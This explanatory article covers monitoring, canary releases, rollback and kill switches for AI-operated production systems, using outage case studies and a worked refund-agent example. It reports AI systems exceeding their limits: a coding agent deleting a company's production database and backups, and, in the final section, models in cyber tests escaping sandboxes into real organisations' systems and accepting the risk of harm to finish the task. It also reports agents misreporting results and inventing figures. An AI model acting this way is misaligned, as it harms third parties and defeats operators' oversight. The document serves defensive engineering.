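# Runtime monitoring, canary deployment and kill switches for AI-operated production systems

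## How AI-operated systems fail after release, and the steps that contain the damage

Runtime monitoring, canary deployment and kill switches limit the damage that a live computer service does when it goes wrong. Runtime monitoring means observing a service while it runs. Canary deployment applies a change to a small part of the traffic before the rest, and a kill switch quickly stops the service or one of its functions. Software engineers used these methods before modern AI, and operators now apply them to *AI-operated production systems*, which are live services where an AI model or agent makes decisions or takes actions that affect real users, data or machines. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases, payment systems or a command line.

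An AI-operated system can pass its tests, run well for weeks and then start causing harm, sometimes after a change that nobody thought was related to it. Operators therefore record what is running, test each change in isolation, expose it to a little traffic, roll it back if it causes problems, monitor the system for as long as it runs, and keep a way to stop it.

### Three kinds of system

A customer-service agent answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and may issue refunds or change bookings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agent systems and interviewed 20 teams. The main users were employees in 52% of the systems and external customers in 40%. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and teams with customer-facing agents relied on fixed sequences of actions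 and on human approval at critical points. The data date from April to November 2025 and probably over-represent the researchers' professional networks, so they may understate how freely agents act now.

A learned classifier inside a network service makes a decision on every request, though it doesn't hold conversations or plan steps. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, runs a machine-learning model that scores each request for signs that it came from a bot. Customers write rules that block requests based on the score. The model depends on a list of traits called the "feature file". Because bot operators change tactics quickly, an automatic query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and each new copy goes out to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a bad copy caused what Cloudflare (2025) described as its worst outage since 2019.

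An agent that repairs infrastructure takes over part of the work of on-call engineers, who answer alarms and restore failing services. Google's *AI in SRE* describes the development of autonomous agents for this work (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running). Teams differ in how much they let such agents do. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team whose agent wrote bug reports and could change nothing, and another whose engineers carried out the actions the agent recommended.

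### Why passing tests is not enough

A conventional software test gives a program a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Engineers rerun the tests whenever the code changes. This works well as long as the same input gives the same output, failures show up as errors, and behaviour stays the same between code changes. AI-operated systems can violate each of these conditions.

The outputs of AI systems are typically non-deterministic, so one input can produce a range of behaviours, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 200, a single test run has a 99.5% chance of missing it, but a service with 100,000 conversations a day will produce it about 500 times daily. Variation can also break the ordinary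 code around a model. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a program that read a model's answers by line position, although the model occasionally left a line out. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that, for software in general, test environments never match production exactly and tests probably do not cover every situation that real traffic brings.

Error codes can miss an AI agent's mistakes. Web services report the result of each request as a number, with 200 for success and numbers in the 400s and 500s for errors, and operators of conventional services watch those numbers closely. An agent that refunds the wrong order still returns a 200. Cloudflare's outage included failures both with and without error codes, because the company was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. On the new version, the bad file caused a crash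 and many errors in the 500s. On the old version, customers saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors.

Agents face the same problem when they read results from their tools. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent 219 altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. All 111 invalid requests returned an error when the service stated its input rules in machine-checkable form. When the rules existed only in prose, 44 of 61 invalid requests returned a normal-looking reply that an agent could not tell apart from a search with no results. Agents noticed these silent failures in 12% of cases. In 41% they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, and in another 12% they invented a figure. Li and Guo both list an affiliation with Monid, the company whose platform carried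 the requests, though they have released their code and transcripts. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a similar problem. An agent without safeguards gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time when it was tested on well-formed replies with wrong contents.

Wu examined 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them, while the tests kept passing during most of them. In one case, an error page got into the text a model was summarising, and the model turned it into a confident report of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of 15 of the incidents found that the system's rule checks had prevented none of them, but that checks added afterwards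 blocked 87% of repeats. The evidence is weak because Wu built and runs the system, and an AI model drafted the paper under his supervision. He also chose only silent incidents, so the 70% figure can't be generalised to all failures. Still, the study suggests that tests are better at preventing a known fault from returning than at finding a new one.

Finally, behaviour can change although nobody has edited the program. Cloudflare's trouble began with a change to database permissions, which caused the query that built the feature file to return duplicate columns from a second database. The file more than doubled in length and passed a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the model had been using. Agents can change behaviour for more reasons. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, observe that a change to a prompt, a model or a tool's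 interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted. A newer model may not improve the service either. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept an old model running beside its successor because the upgrade broke existing workflows. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products.

Here, *release* means any change to what determines the system's behaviour, including the model, prompt, tools, permissions, memory rules, configuration and data files. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, but that figure covers Google's services in general, and the share may differ for AI-operated services. *Drift* is gradual change in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour after release, and it can occur without a new release.

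### A refund agent and the order of defence

In this invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day and takes about five tool actions in each, such as looking up an order or checking a payment. One conversation in ten ends in a refund, and the average refund is $40. The agent therefore takes about 500,000 tool actions a day, including 10,000 refunds worth $400,000.

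The shop's engineers begin with a record of everything that makes up the running system. This record lets them identify the *known-good version*, the last complete recorded version that ran acceptably and that they can restore. They test a change, such as a new prompt, in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach real users, data or networks. They may then run the new version in *shadow mode*, where it processes copies of live requests and the shop discards its outputs, so no customer receives a refund from it.

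The *canary* is the small share of live traffic or machines that receives a change first, for a limited time. Engineers compare it with the *control group*, the traffic still on the old version. If the canary refunds twice as much per conversation as the control group, something is probably wrong. *Rollback* returns the system to a known-good version. According to arc42, a reference collection on software quality, rollback redirects traffic immediately but does not by itself restore correctness if the faulty version has written bad data. Once a refund has left the shop's account, nobody can undo it, so the shop needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as reclaiming the payment.

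A *monitor* is a process that observes a running system and raises an alarm, blocks an action or triggers a rollback. It runs during the canary and for as long as the system operates afterwards. The last resort is the *kill switch*, a mechanism prepared in advance that quickly stops a system or one of its functions without a new release. The shop must also choose a *safe state*, the condition the system is left in after a stop, so that the stop itself does little harm. For example, the agent might keep answering questions while refund requests wait for a member of staff.

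### The exposure formula

*Exposure* is the amount of harm a fault can do before somebody or something stops it. A simple product gives a first estimate:

exposure = rate of action × share of traffic × share of actions that are faulty × cost of each × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a guide for Google Cloud, Sachto (2022) uses similar quantities to judge whether a service can meet its service level objectives (SLOs), which are reliability targets. She combines time to detect, time to repair, time between failures and the share of users affected. The exposure formula divides time to repair into time to decide and time to stop, because different measures shorten each. It leaves out how often faults occur because it describes a single fault.

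Suppose a shop issues 10,000 refunds of $40 a day, or about 6.9 a minute. A faulty release makes every refund wrong, and the shop loses the full $40 each time. If the refunds stop after 30 minutes, a release to all traffic produces about 208 wrong refunds and costs about $8,300. A release to 5% of traffic would cost about $420. Google's chapter on canaries includes the same calculation for errors, in which a version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic adds 1 percentage point to the overall error rate.

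At full traffic, each minute costs about $278. Sachto gives the example of a log system that takes five minutes to process entries, so every alarm based on it is five minutes late. For the refund agent, that delay alone would cost about $1,400.

Suppose also that the 30 minutes consist of 15 to detect the fault, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to stop the refunds. The table shows what each step contributes by changing one thing from this baseline in each row.

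| Step | Term it reduces | Effect on the $8,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Record what runs | Time to decide | Staff know which version to restore and decide in 5 minutes: about $6,900 |
| Test in isolation | Share of actions that are faulty | Tests catch most of the fault, and one refund in ten is still wrong: about $830 |
| Canary | Share of traffic | 5% of traffic receives the change: about $420 |
| Automatic rollback | Time to decide and time to stop | The old version returns one minute after detection: about $4,400 |
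| Monitor | Time to detect; also the share of faulty actions, if it blocks them | An alarm sounds after 5 minutes: about $5,600 |
| Kill switch | Time to stop | Refunds cease one minute after the decision: about $7,200 |

The kill switch reduces the damage least in this example only because stopping the agent took just five minutes without it. It may also help staff decide sooner, since they can use it before they know the cause. Limits on what the agent may do can reduce the remaining terms, the rate of action and the cost of each action. Examples are a cap on refunds per hour and a cap on the size of a single refund.

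Real incidents can divide the time between detecting, deciding and stopping very differently. Cloudflare's timeline lists the first customer errors at 11:28, although its text dates the start to 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, the team was confident of the cause at 13:37, and most services worked again at 14:30. Counted from 11:28, that is 3 minutes to detect, 126 to decide and 53 to stop. Deciding took so long partly because good and bad files alternated, which made the network recover and fail again, and partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence, which strengthened the suspicion of an attack. The refund agent, left at full traffic for the same 182 minutes, would issue about 1,260 wrong refunds at a cost of some $50,600, and faster detection would prevent almost none of that loss because detection took only 3 of those minutes.

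The estimate assumes even traffic throughout the day and treats its terms as independent, which they are not. At 5% of traffic, the fault causes about ten wrong refunds in half an hour, which are easier to overlook than 208. If nobody notices for ten hours, the canary causes as many wrong refunds as the full release did in 30 minutes.

A more serious limitation is that the formula counts only harm with a price. If the agent shows one customer another's home address, a $40 entry doesn't represent the damage, and a later payment can't undo the disclosure. The formula also assumes that harm accumulates over many small actions, but an agent with wide permissions can do most of its damage in one. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. By its founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database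 and backups on 24 April 2026, in nine seconds and with a single call to its cloud provider. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but in the meantime some rental firms could find no records for people who had come to collect their cars. Nobody can detect such an action and stop it within nine seconds, so the safeguard has to be in place before the agent attempts it. The system can either deny the agent permission or hold the call until a person approves it.

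## Deciding what counts as a release and recording the version to return to

A rollback works only if the operator has kept a complete copy of the version to return to. For an ordinary program, that copy is mostly code. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on parts that people outside the engineering team may edit every day. The operator therefore has to decide which edits must go through the release process, and has to record every part well enough to restore it.

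### The parts that need a version

The table lists the parts that can change the refund agent's behaviour. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file's contents, and practically any change to the contents gives a different string. Sampling settings control how random the model's choice of words is, and effort settings control how much it reasons before answering.

| Part | How to version it | Who can usually change it |
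|---|---|---|
| Model weights on the shop's own machines | Keep every weight file with its hash | Machine-learning engineers, automatic training jobs |
| A supplier's hosted model | Record the supplier and the exact model name; keep the results of regular test requests | The supplier |
| Prompt | Keep the text in the same repository as the code | Engineers, product and support staff |
| Sampling and effort settings | Write every value into a settings file, including defaults | Engineers; the supplier, if it changes a default |
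| Tools | Record each tool's version, description and input rules | Engineers, outside vendors |
| Permissions | Store access rules as files and log every grant | Security staff, database administrators |
| Memory | Take dated snapshots and note the format | The agent, and customers through what they tell it |
| Retrieved documents | Take snapshots of the collection; save what each conversation retrieved | Support, legal and marketing staff, outside websites |
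| Configuration and data files | Number and keep every copy, including automatic ones | Engineers, scheduled jobs |

The shop can tie these parts together with a manifest, a file that lists the exact version of each one. If every conversation's log includes the manifest's hash, staff can see which version issued a wrong refund and which earlier version behaved well. Restoring a single part is risky because the old version may never have run with the current versions of the other parts. For example, an old prompt may tell the agent to give the refund tool an order number, while the current tool expects a payment number. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests that a complete recovery package may need the earlier configuration, tool versions, traffic routing, information on memory format compatibility, and any steps needed to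 convert data back.

Tasks already under way also need the version they started on. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gradually moved traffic from the old version of its research agent to the new one while keeping both running, because an update could otherwise reach an agent in the middle of its work.

Retrieved documents are easy to overlook because the people who edit them may not know that an agent reads them. Suppose that on Friday evening a support employee rewrites the shop's returns page and accidentally drops the 30-day limit. One refund in ten is now wrong. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, the agent has issued 2,500 wrong refunds worth $100,000. If the new page had gone to 5% of traffic first, the same delay in noticing the error would have cost about $5,000. A manifest that leaves out the documents would also mislead the engineers by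 showing the same version before and after the edit.

### Data files that skipped the release process

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 came from a similar gap. The company was introducing new database permissions to one part of the database cluster at a time, but the feature file built from that database went straight to every machine on the network. The gradual rollout therefore gave no protection, and it caused good and bad files to alternate, which confused the engineers. The query that built the file did not name the database it should read, which had been harmless under the old permissions. The receiving software crashed on the oversized file instead of rejecting it and keeping the previous copy.

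Cloudflare had earlier copies of the file to return to. After engineers concluded that the file was the cause, they began to restore an old version. At 14:24 they confirmed that it worked and stopped the automatic distribution of new files. Stopping it was essential because the next run could have replaced the restored file with another bad one. They then put the old file into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the traffic software. Most services recovered within minutes, and the rest by 17:06.

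Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains why nobody caught the file earlier. New software versions went to employees' traffic first and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the deployment system could revert them automatically. Configuration changes used a separate system that reaches 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare valued this speed for responding to attackers but concluded that few changes need it. Another instant configuration change had caused a shorter outage on 5 December.

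The security company CrowdStrike also treated software and configuration differently. Its Falcon sensor watches customers' computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection rules, which the company classed as configuration data, did not go through these stages. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule file that crashed Windows computers.

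CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 input fields in the definition of the rules and the 20 that the sensor supplied. The tests and the first four sets of rules had used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and the operating system crashed. The program that checked rule files before release missed the problem because it also expected 21 inputs.

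CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this protected only computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported, and the crashes left machines restarting repeatedly. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of Windows sensors back online. The faulty file contained rules written by engineers and was unrelated to the sensor's AI models, so the case is evidence about data files in general. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing rule files to a canary first and then in stages, and gave customers control over when and where they receive them.

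Cloudflare's remedy, completed in spring 2026, includes a system called Snapstone. According to Cloudflare, Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and rolls back automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for any unit of configuration they define, from a data file to a single setting. Previously, each team had to build gradual configuration release for itself, and many parts of the network lacked it.

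Cloudflare also changed the programs that read configuration so that, where possible, they keep the last good file when they receive an unreadable one. If a program has no good copy, it either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, whichever does less harm. The bot classifier lets traffic through.

Cloudflare expects the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is convincing for a file that crashes the software, but less so for one that produces bad decisions without errors, as happened on Cloudflare's older traffic software. To catch that kind of fault, health checks would have to monitor bot scores as well as errors. A file that changes every five minutes also leaves little time to observe one copy before the next arrives. Operators can overlap releases, as Cloudflare does for the service that runs customers'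 programs, where it started more than 50 deployments in one week.

The change has a short track record. Cloudflare lists one more outage of its own after December 2025, on 20 February 2026, while the work was still under way. Even a long period without an outage as large as November's would be weak evidence that the change helped, since such outages were rare before it too.

### Models that change behind an API

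Many operators rent a model through a supplier's API. They can usually choose between a pinned version, whose name should always refer to the same model, and an alias, a general name that the supplier can point to a newer model at any time. An operator that uses an alias therefore receives new releases on the supplier's schedule, for all its traffic at once. With a pinned version, it can put the newer model through its own tests and canary first. It still needs a replacement ready, because suppliers eventually retire old versions, and a retired model can no longer be part of a known-good version.

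Even a pinned model can change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers may replace hardware or software, modify a model to resist new attacks, or quietly serve a compressed version to save money, and that customers have had no practical way to check. It also describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

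The 2025 method for detecting such changes uses the probabilities behind a model's words. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x" many times and asks for one token in return. Because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, it averages each token's log probability over a set of earlier replies and a set of later ones, and then computes

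S = (1/n) × Σ |earlier average − later average|

where n is the number of different tokens in the replies. It then shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates S. If only a few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915. Repeating 100 questions from a standard knowledge test scored 0.878, and comparing longer answers scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the two best methods overlap, so the clearer advantage is cost. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the knowledge questions and $146 for the longer answers.

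The team also monitored 189 live endpoints (addresses where a supplier serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. It found 36 likely changes at six of the ten suppliers, or between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year. An operator who depends on one of these endpoints can expect roughly one change a year. However, only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

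The 2026 method needs only the model's text. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its top choice. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature), so two tokens with equal scores each appear half the time. If a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the favoured token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, which almost never appears.

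The method finds such ties by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs that Chauvin and colleagues tried. The operator later repeats the chosen inputs and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. In tests on altered models, the method was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

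An alarm from either method shows only that the outputs have changed. The cause could be a different model or just different graphics processors, and neither method measures whether refund decisions got worse, so the shop should respond by rerunning its own tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing replies against a range of legitimate ways of serving the same model. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints in the trial. It could also detect a supplier that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, and the few hundred requests this took cost cents. It presumably works only for models with public weights, because it scores the replies on the auditor's own machines.

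### Agents that change themselves

Some agents change while they run, without anyone submitting an edit. An agent with learned memory stores notes from earlier work and reads them later. An agent with self-written skills saves instructions or small programs it wrote for one task and reuses them. Online training adjusts the model's weights using live data. A release process that starts when an engineer submits code will miss all of these changes.

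The effect of a stored note depends on which conversations the agent reads it in. A note that one customer prefers email affects only that customer, but a note that damaged-parcel claims don't need a photo changes the refund policy for 100,000 conversations a day if the agent reads it in every conversation. The shop can let the agent write notes about individual customers freely, but hold back the general ones, collect them each night into a new memory snapshot, and treat that snapshot as a release.

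Lonkar proposes a procedure with four states for such updates:

1. *Candidate*: the agent or another program proposes a change, and the operator freezes it so that nothing can alter it further.
2. *Audit-passed*: the candidate has passed tests on fresh cases that played no part in creating it, along with mandatory checks such as limits on permissions.
3. *Canary*: the candidate runs with limits on its traffic, users, tools or number of actions.
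4. *Committed*: the candidate has met the canary criteria, which the operator set in advance, and becomes the permanent version.

A candidate that fails the audit never reaches users, and one that fails its canary is replaced by the previous version. To pass the audit, a candidate must beat the current version on at least one main objective by a margin fixed beforehand. It must also stay within a set tolerance of an older reference version on every ability the operator wants to protect. The fixed reference prevents a slow decline. If each update could be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could lose 20 points without any breaking the rule. When the operator replaces the reference, the procedure compares the new one with the old one and adds that tolerance to the total permitted loss.

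The candidate must stay frozen during its canary so that the version being observed is the one that passed the audit. Suppose the refund agent can write general notes during a three-day canary. It refunds 10% of conversations on the first two days, then writes a bad note and refunds 20% on the third. The average is 13.3%, which matches neither version and hides the latest one's higher refund rate. If the shop then commits the agent, it commits a version it has observed for only one day. Lonkar therefore treats every version produced by learning during a canary as a new candidate, unless the operator has a separately justified method for online learning.

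The only evidence for the procedure comes from simulation, and Lonkar says it still needs a trial with a real agent. The simulation ran 3,000 series of ten updates, and each update had an even chance of being harmful. When an automatic grader overrated new versions by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that trusted the grader accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 series. Correcting the grader against a more trusted assessment reduced this to zero. But in a further test where the correction used unrepresentative cases, harmful updates got through in all 3,000 series.

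The audit also requires a lot of testing. In Lonkar's planning example, the first update needs 84,564 test results for each measure, and 67,651 of those also need the trusted assessment. If a person spent one minute on each assessment, a single measure would take more than 1,100 hours. The hundredth update would need 231,929 results, because the procedure becomes stricter as the number of updates grows. These figures are deliberately cautious, but they make a full audit impractical for nightly memory updates. More realistically, the shop would use automatic checks and a small canary each night, and save the full audit for larger changes.

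### Approving a system that will keep changing

Certification is another difficulty, because an approval applies to a particular system and a new version may count as a different one. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for robots controlled by language models. Standard canary tools change a system's identifying hash with every new version, which could force the operator to certify the robot again each time. The paper's method calculates the hash from the prompt, the policies, the assigned persona, the version of the underlying software and the names of the robot's abilities, such as "grasp", but leaves out the abilities' version numbers. The hash stayed the same through 100 canary cycles on a simulated robot arm, while a variant that included those version numbers produced three different hashes in every cycle.

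The result follows largely from the choice of what to include in the hash, an objection that Qin and colleagues discuss. They warn that a stable identity does not mean stable behaviour, since a new version of "grasp" could use more force under the same hash. Lonkar's procedure hashes the content of the candidate, so any change to the content changes the hash. A shop that wants to roll back needs this kind of hash. If it recorded only that the agent has a tool called "issue refund", a version with a $100 limit and one with no limit would look identical in the logs. The ICAN-Deploy hash is better suited to linking the records of one certified machine across versions.

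The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A device's maker normally needs to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the maker can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission. For devices with AI software, FDA guidance asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

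Like Lonkar's procedure, such a plan sets the tests and limits before anyone sees the results. It goes further than ICAN-Deploy because it restricts what a new version may do. The refund shop could write a similar plan. It might allow nightly memory snapshots to go to a canary automatically if they pass a fixed set of test conversations and do not change the refund limit, but require a named manager to approve a new payment tool or wider permissions.

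## Testing a change in a sandbox and on copied traffic

The fixed set of test conversations in the shop's plan is the simplest of three ways to test a change before it affects a customer. The other two are running the agent in a sandbox with simulated tools and running it in shadow mode on copies of live requests. The table lists all three in order of realism.

| Test | What it can find | What it costs | What it misses |
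|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluation set | Known faults that return; large falls in quality | Writing the cases and grading the results | Cases nobody thought to include; the effects of actions |
| Sandbox tasks with simulated tools | Wrong or badly ordered actions; poor recovery from errors | Building copies of real systems and keeping them current | Differences between the copies and the real systems |
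| Shadow mode | Requests nobody expected; crashes; slow replies | A second set of model and tool calls for each copied request | Anything that depends on the new version's actions taking effect |

### Evaluation sets and their error bars

An evaluation set is a list of inputs with a rule for grading each result. For the refund agent, one entry might contain a customer's message, the order record and the correct decision, such as refusing because the order is 45 days old. Ordinary code can grade a decision or an amount, but a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is clear, and both can make mistakes.

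*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety and security methods (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), recommends that developers measure an agent's steps as well as its final decision, for example how often it breaks a constraint. The refund agent might reach the right decision after opening another customer's order, and a grade for the decision alone would miss the privacy breach.

Suppose the new version passes 475 of 500 test conversations, or 95%. If the conversations are independent, the uncertainty of a pass rate p from n conversations is

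standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which here is 0.97 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the true rate about 95% of the time, so the true rate is probably between 93.1% and 96.9%. With 100,000 conversations a day, that means anything from 3,100 to 6,900 failures daily.

The difference between two versions' measured results is uncertain because both measurements are. If the shop tests each version on its own 500 conversations, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Suppose the shop accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The fall must then be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm risk plus 0.84 for the chance of detection), or 4.6 points, from 95% to 90.4%. A release could therefore fail 4,600 more customers a day and still have a one-in-five chance of passing.

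Running both versions on the same 500 conversations works better than running them on different ones, because only the conversations where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose the new version fails 15 that the old one passed, and passes 3 that the old one failed. Its pass rate falls by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance if the two versions had been run on different conversations. On the same conversations, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

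This helps less when more results change at random, which the shop can measure by running the old version twice. If 1% of conversations flip at random in each direction, the smallest fall the set can detect with 80% probability is about 2.7 points. If 2.5% flip in each direction, the smallest is about 3.7 points.

Reliably detecting a one-point drop would take around 8,100 separate conversations for each version. Grading them at two minutes each would take a person 270 hours per version, compared with 17 hours for 500 conversations.

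A random sample of 500 conversations contains only about 50 refunds, so a 95% pass rate on those is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The shop can include more refunds and weight the results to match live traffic. It should also avoid generating all 500 from a few templates, since ten versions of one complaint may reveal little more than one. Even a good sample of 500 has a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000.

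### The layers of a sandbox

The agent can carry out a whole task in a sandbox, so engineers can see, for example, whether it pays a refund before checking that the order exists. The sandbox needs several layers of isolation because any one of them may be set up wrongly.

| Layer | What it does | Check before a test starts |
|---|---|---|
| Process or virtual machine | Separates the agent's programs from others on the same computer | Confirm which kind of isolation is running and that the agent has no access to the host computer |
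| File system | Provides a temporary disk with test files only | Search the disk for customer data and passwords |
| Credentials | Provides keys that work only on test systems | Confirm that the real systems reject every key |
| Outbound network | Blocks every connection that is not on a short list | Try to contact an outside server that the shop owns, and confirm in that server's log that nothing arrived |
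| Stand-ins | Replace payments, email and the order database with imitations | Issue a test refund and confirm that the real payment account shows no entry |

The first layer varies in strength. A container isolates a group of processes but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host.

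The network layer usually needs one opening, because an agent that uses a hosted model has to reach the supplier's API. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to allow only this connection by default when they test models for hacking ability, and to keep the API key outside the sandbox. A small relay program can add the key to each request so the agent never holds it.

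How realistic a sandbox test is depends on the stand-ins for real services. The simplest stand-in for a payment service accepts every refund request. A real payment service may also refuse the request, respond slowly, or issue the refund without confirming it. An agent that retries after a missing confirmation pays twice, and engineers will discover this only if the stand-in can also omit the confirmation. The stand-ins must also be consistent with each other, so after a refund, the imitation order database should show the order as refunded.

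Google warns that artificial traffic covers a program's code well but does not reproduce every state of a live system, such as the contents of its caches. It can also be dangerous on a billing system, which may start charging real customers' cards. Engineers can exclude the payment functions, but then those functions go untested.

Some developers use another model to generate the tools' responses. Anthropic did this when it tested models on simulated versions of recent security incidents. Developers then don't have to build an imitation of every system, but the model generating the responses may contradict itself, for instance by reporting that a parcel was delivered and later that it was never sent.

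A partly isolated sandbox can do damage even when every test passes. If the shop's engineers leave the live payment key in place, the agent will issue about 50 real refunds, or $2,000, each time they run a random set of 500 conversations. The results look normal because the agent's decisions are all correct.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Several AI developers discovered in 2026 that supposedly isolated tests had reached real systems. The tests measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and the developers had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have.

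After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of them Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data.

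The runs took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not limit where a model could search for its target.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified all three incidents the next day. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

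In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for roughly seven months. The July search had missed a group of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident of similar severity.

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. Meta said in August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had broken into a third-party service (CTV News). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular informed the affected developers in late July and regards the breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI,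 Meta and Google as one issue.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces that issue to a single test scenario. Its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real domain, and their background check missed the match. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios and Anthropic mentions a shared name in only one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the company had not said how many incidents there were in total. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended".

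Several conditions made the fault hard to notice. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of runs. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A hacking test fills its logs with permitted attacks, and conventional monitoring tools flag those too. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, which can easily miss incidents this rare.

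Constantin argues that a single misconfigured supplier is a different problem from four developers independently losing control of their models. The common cause supports this view, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But it has withdrawn part of its July explanation that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

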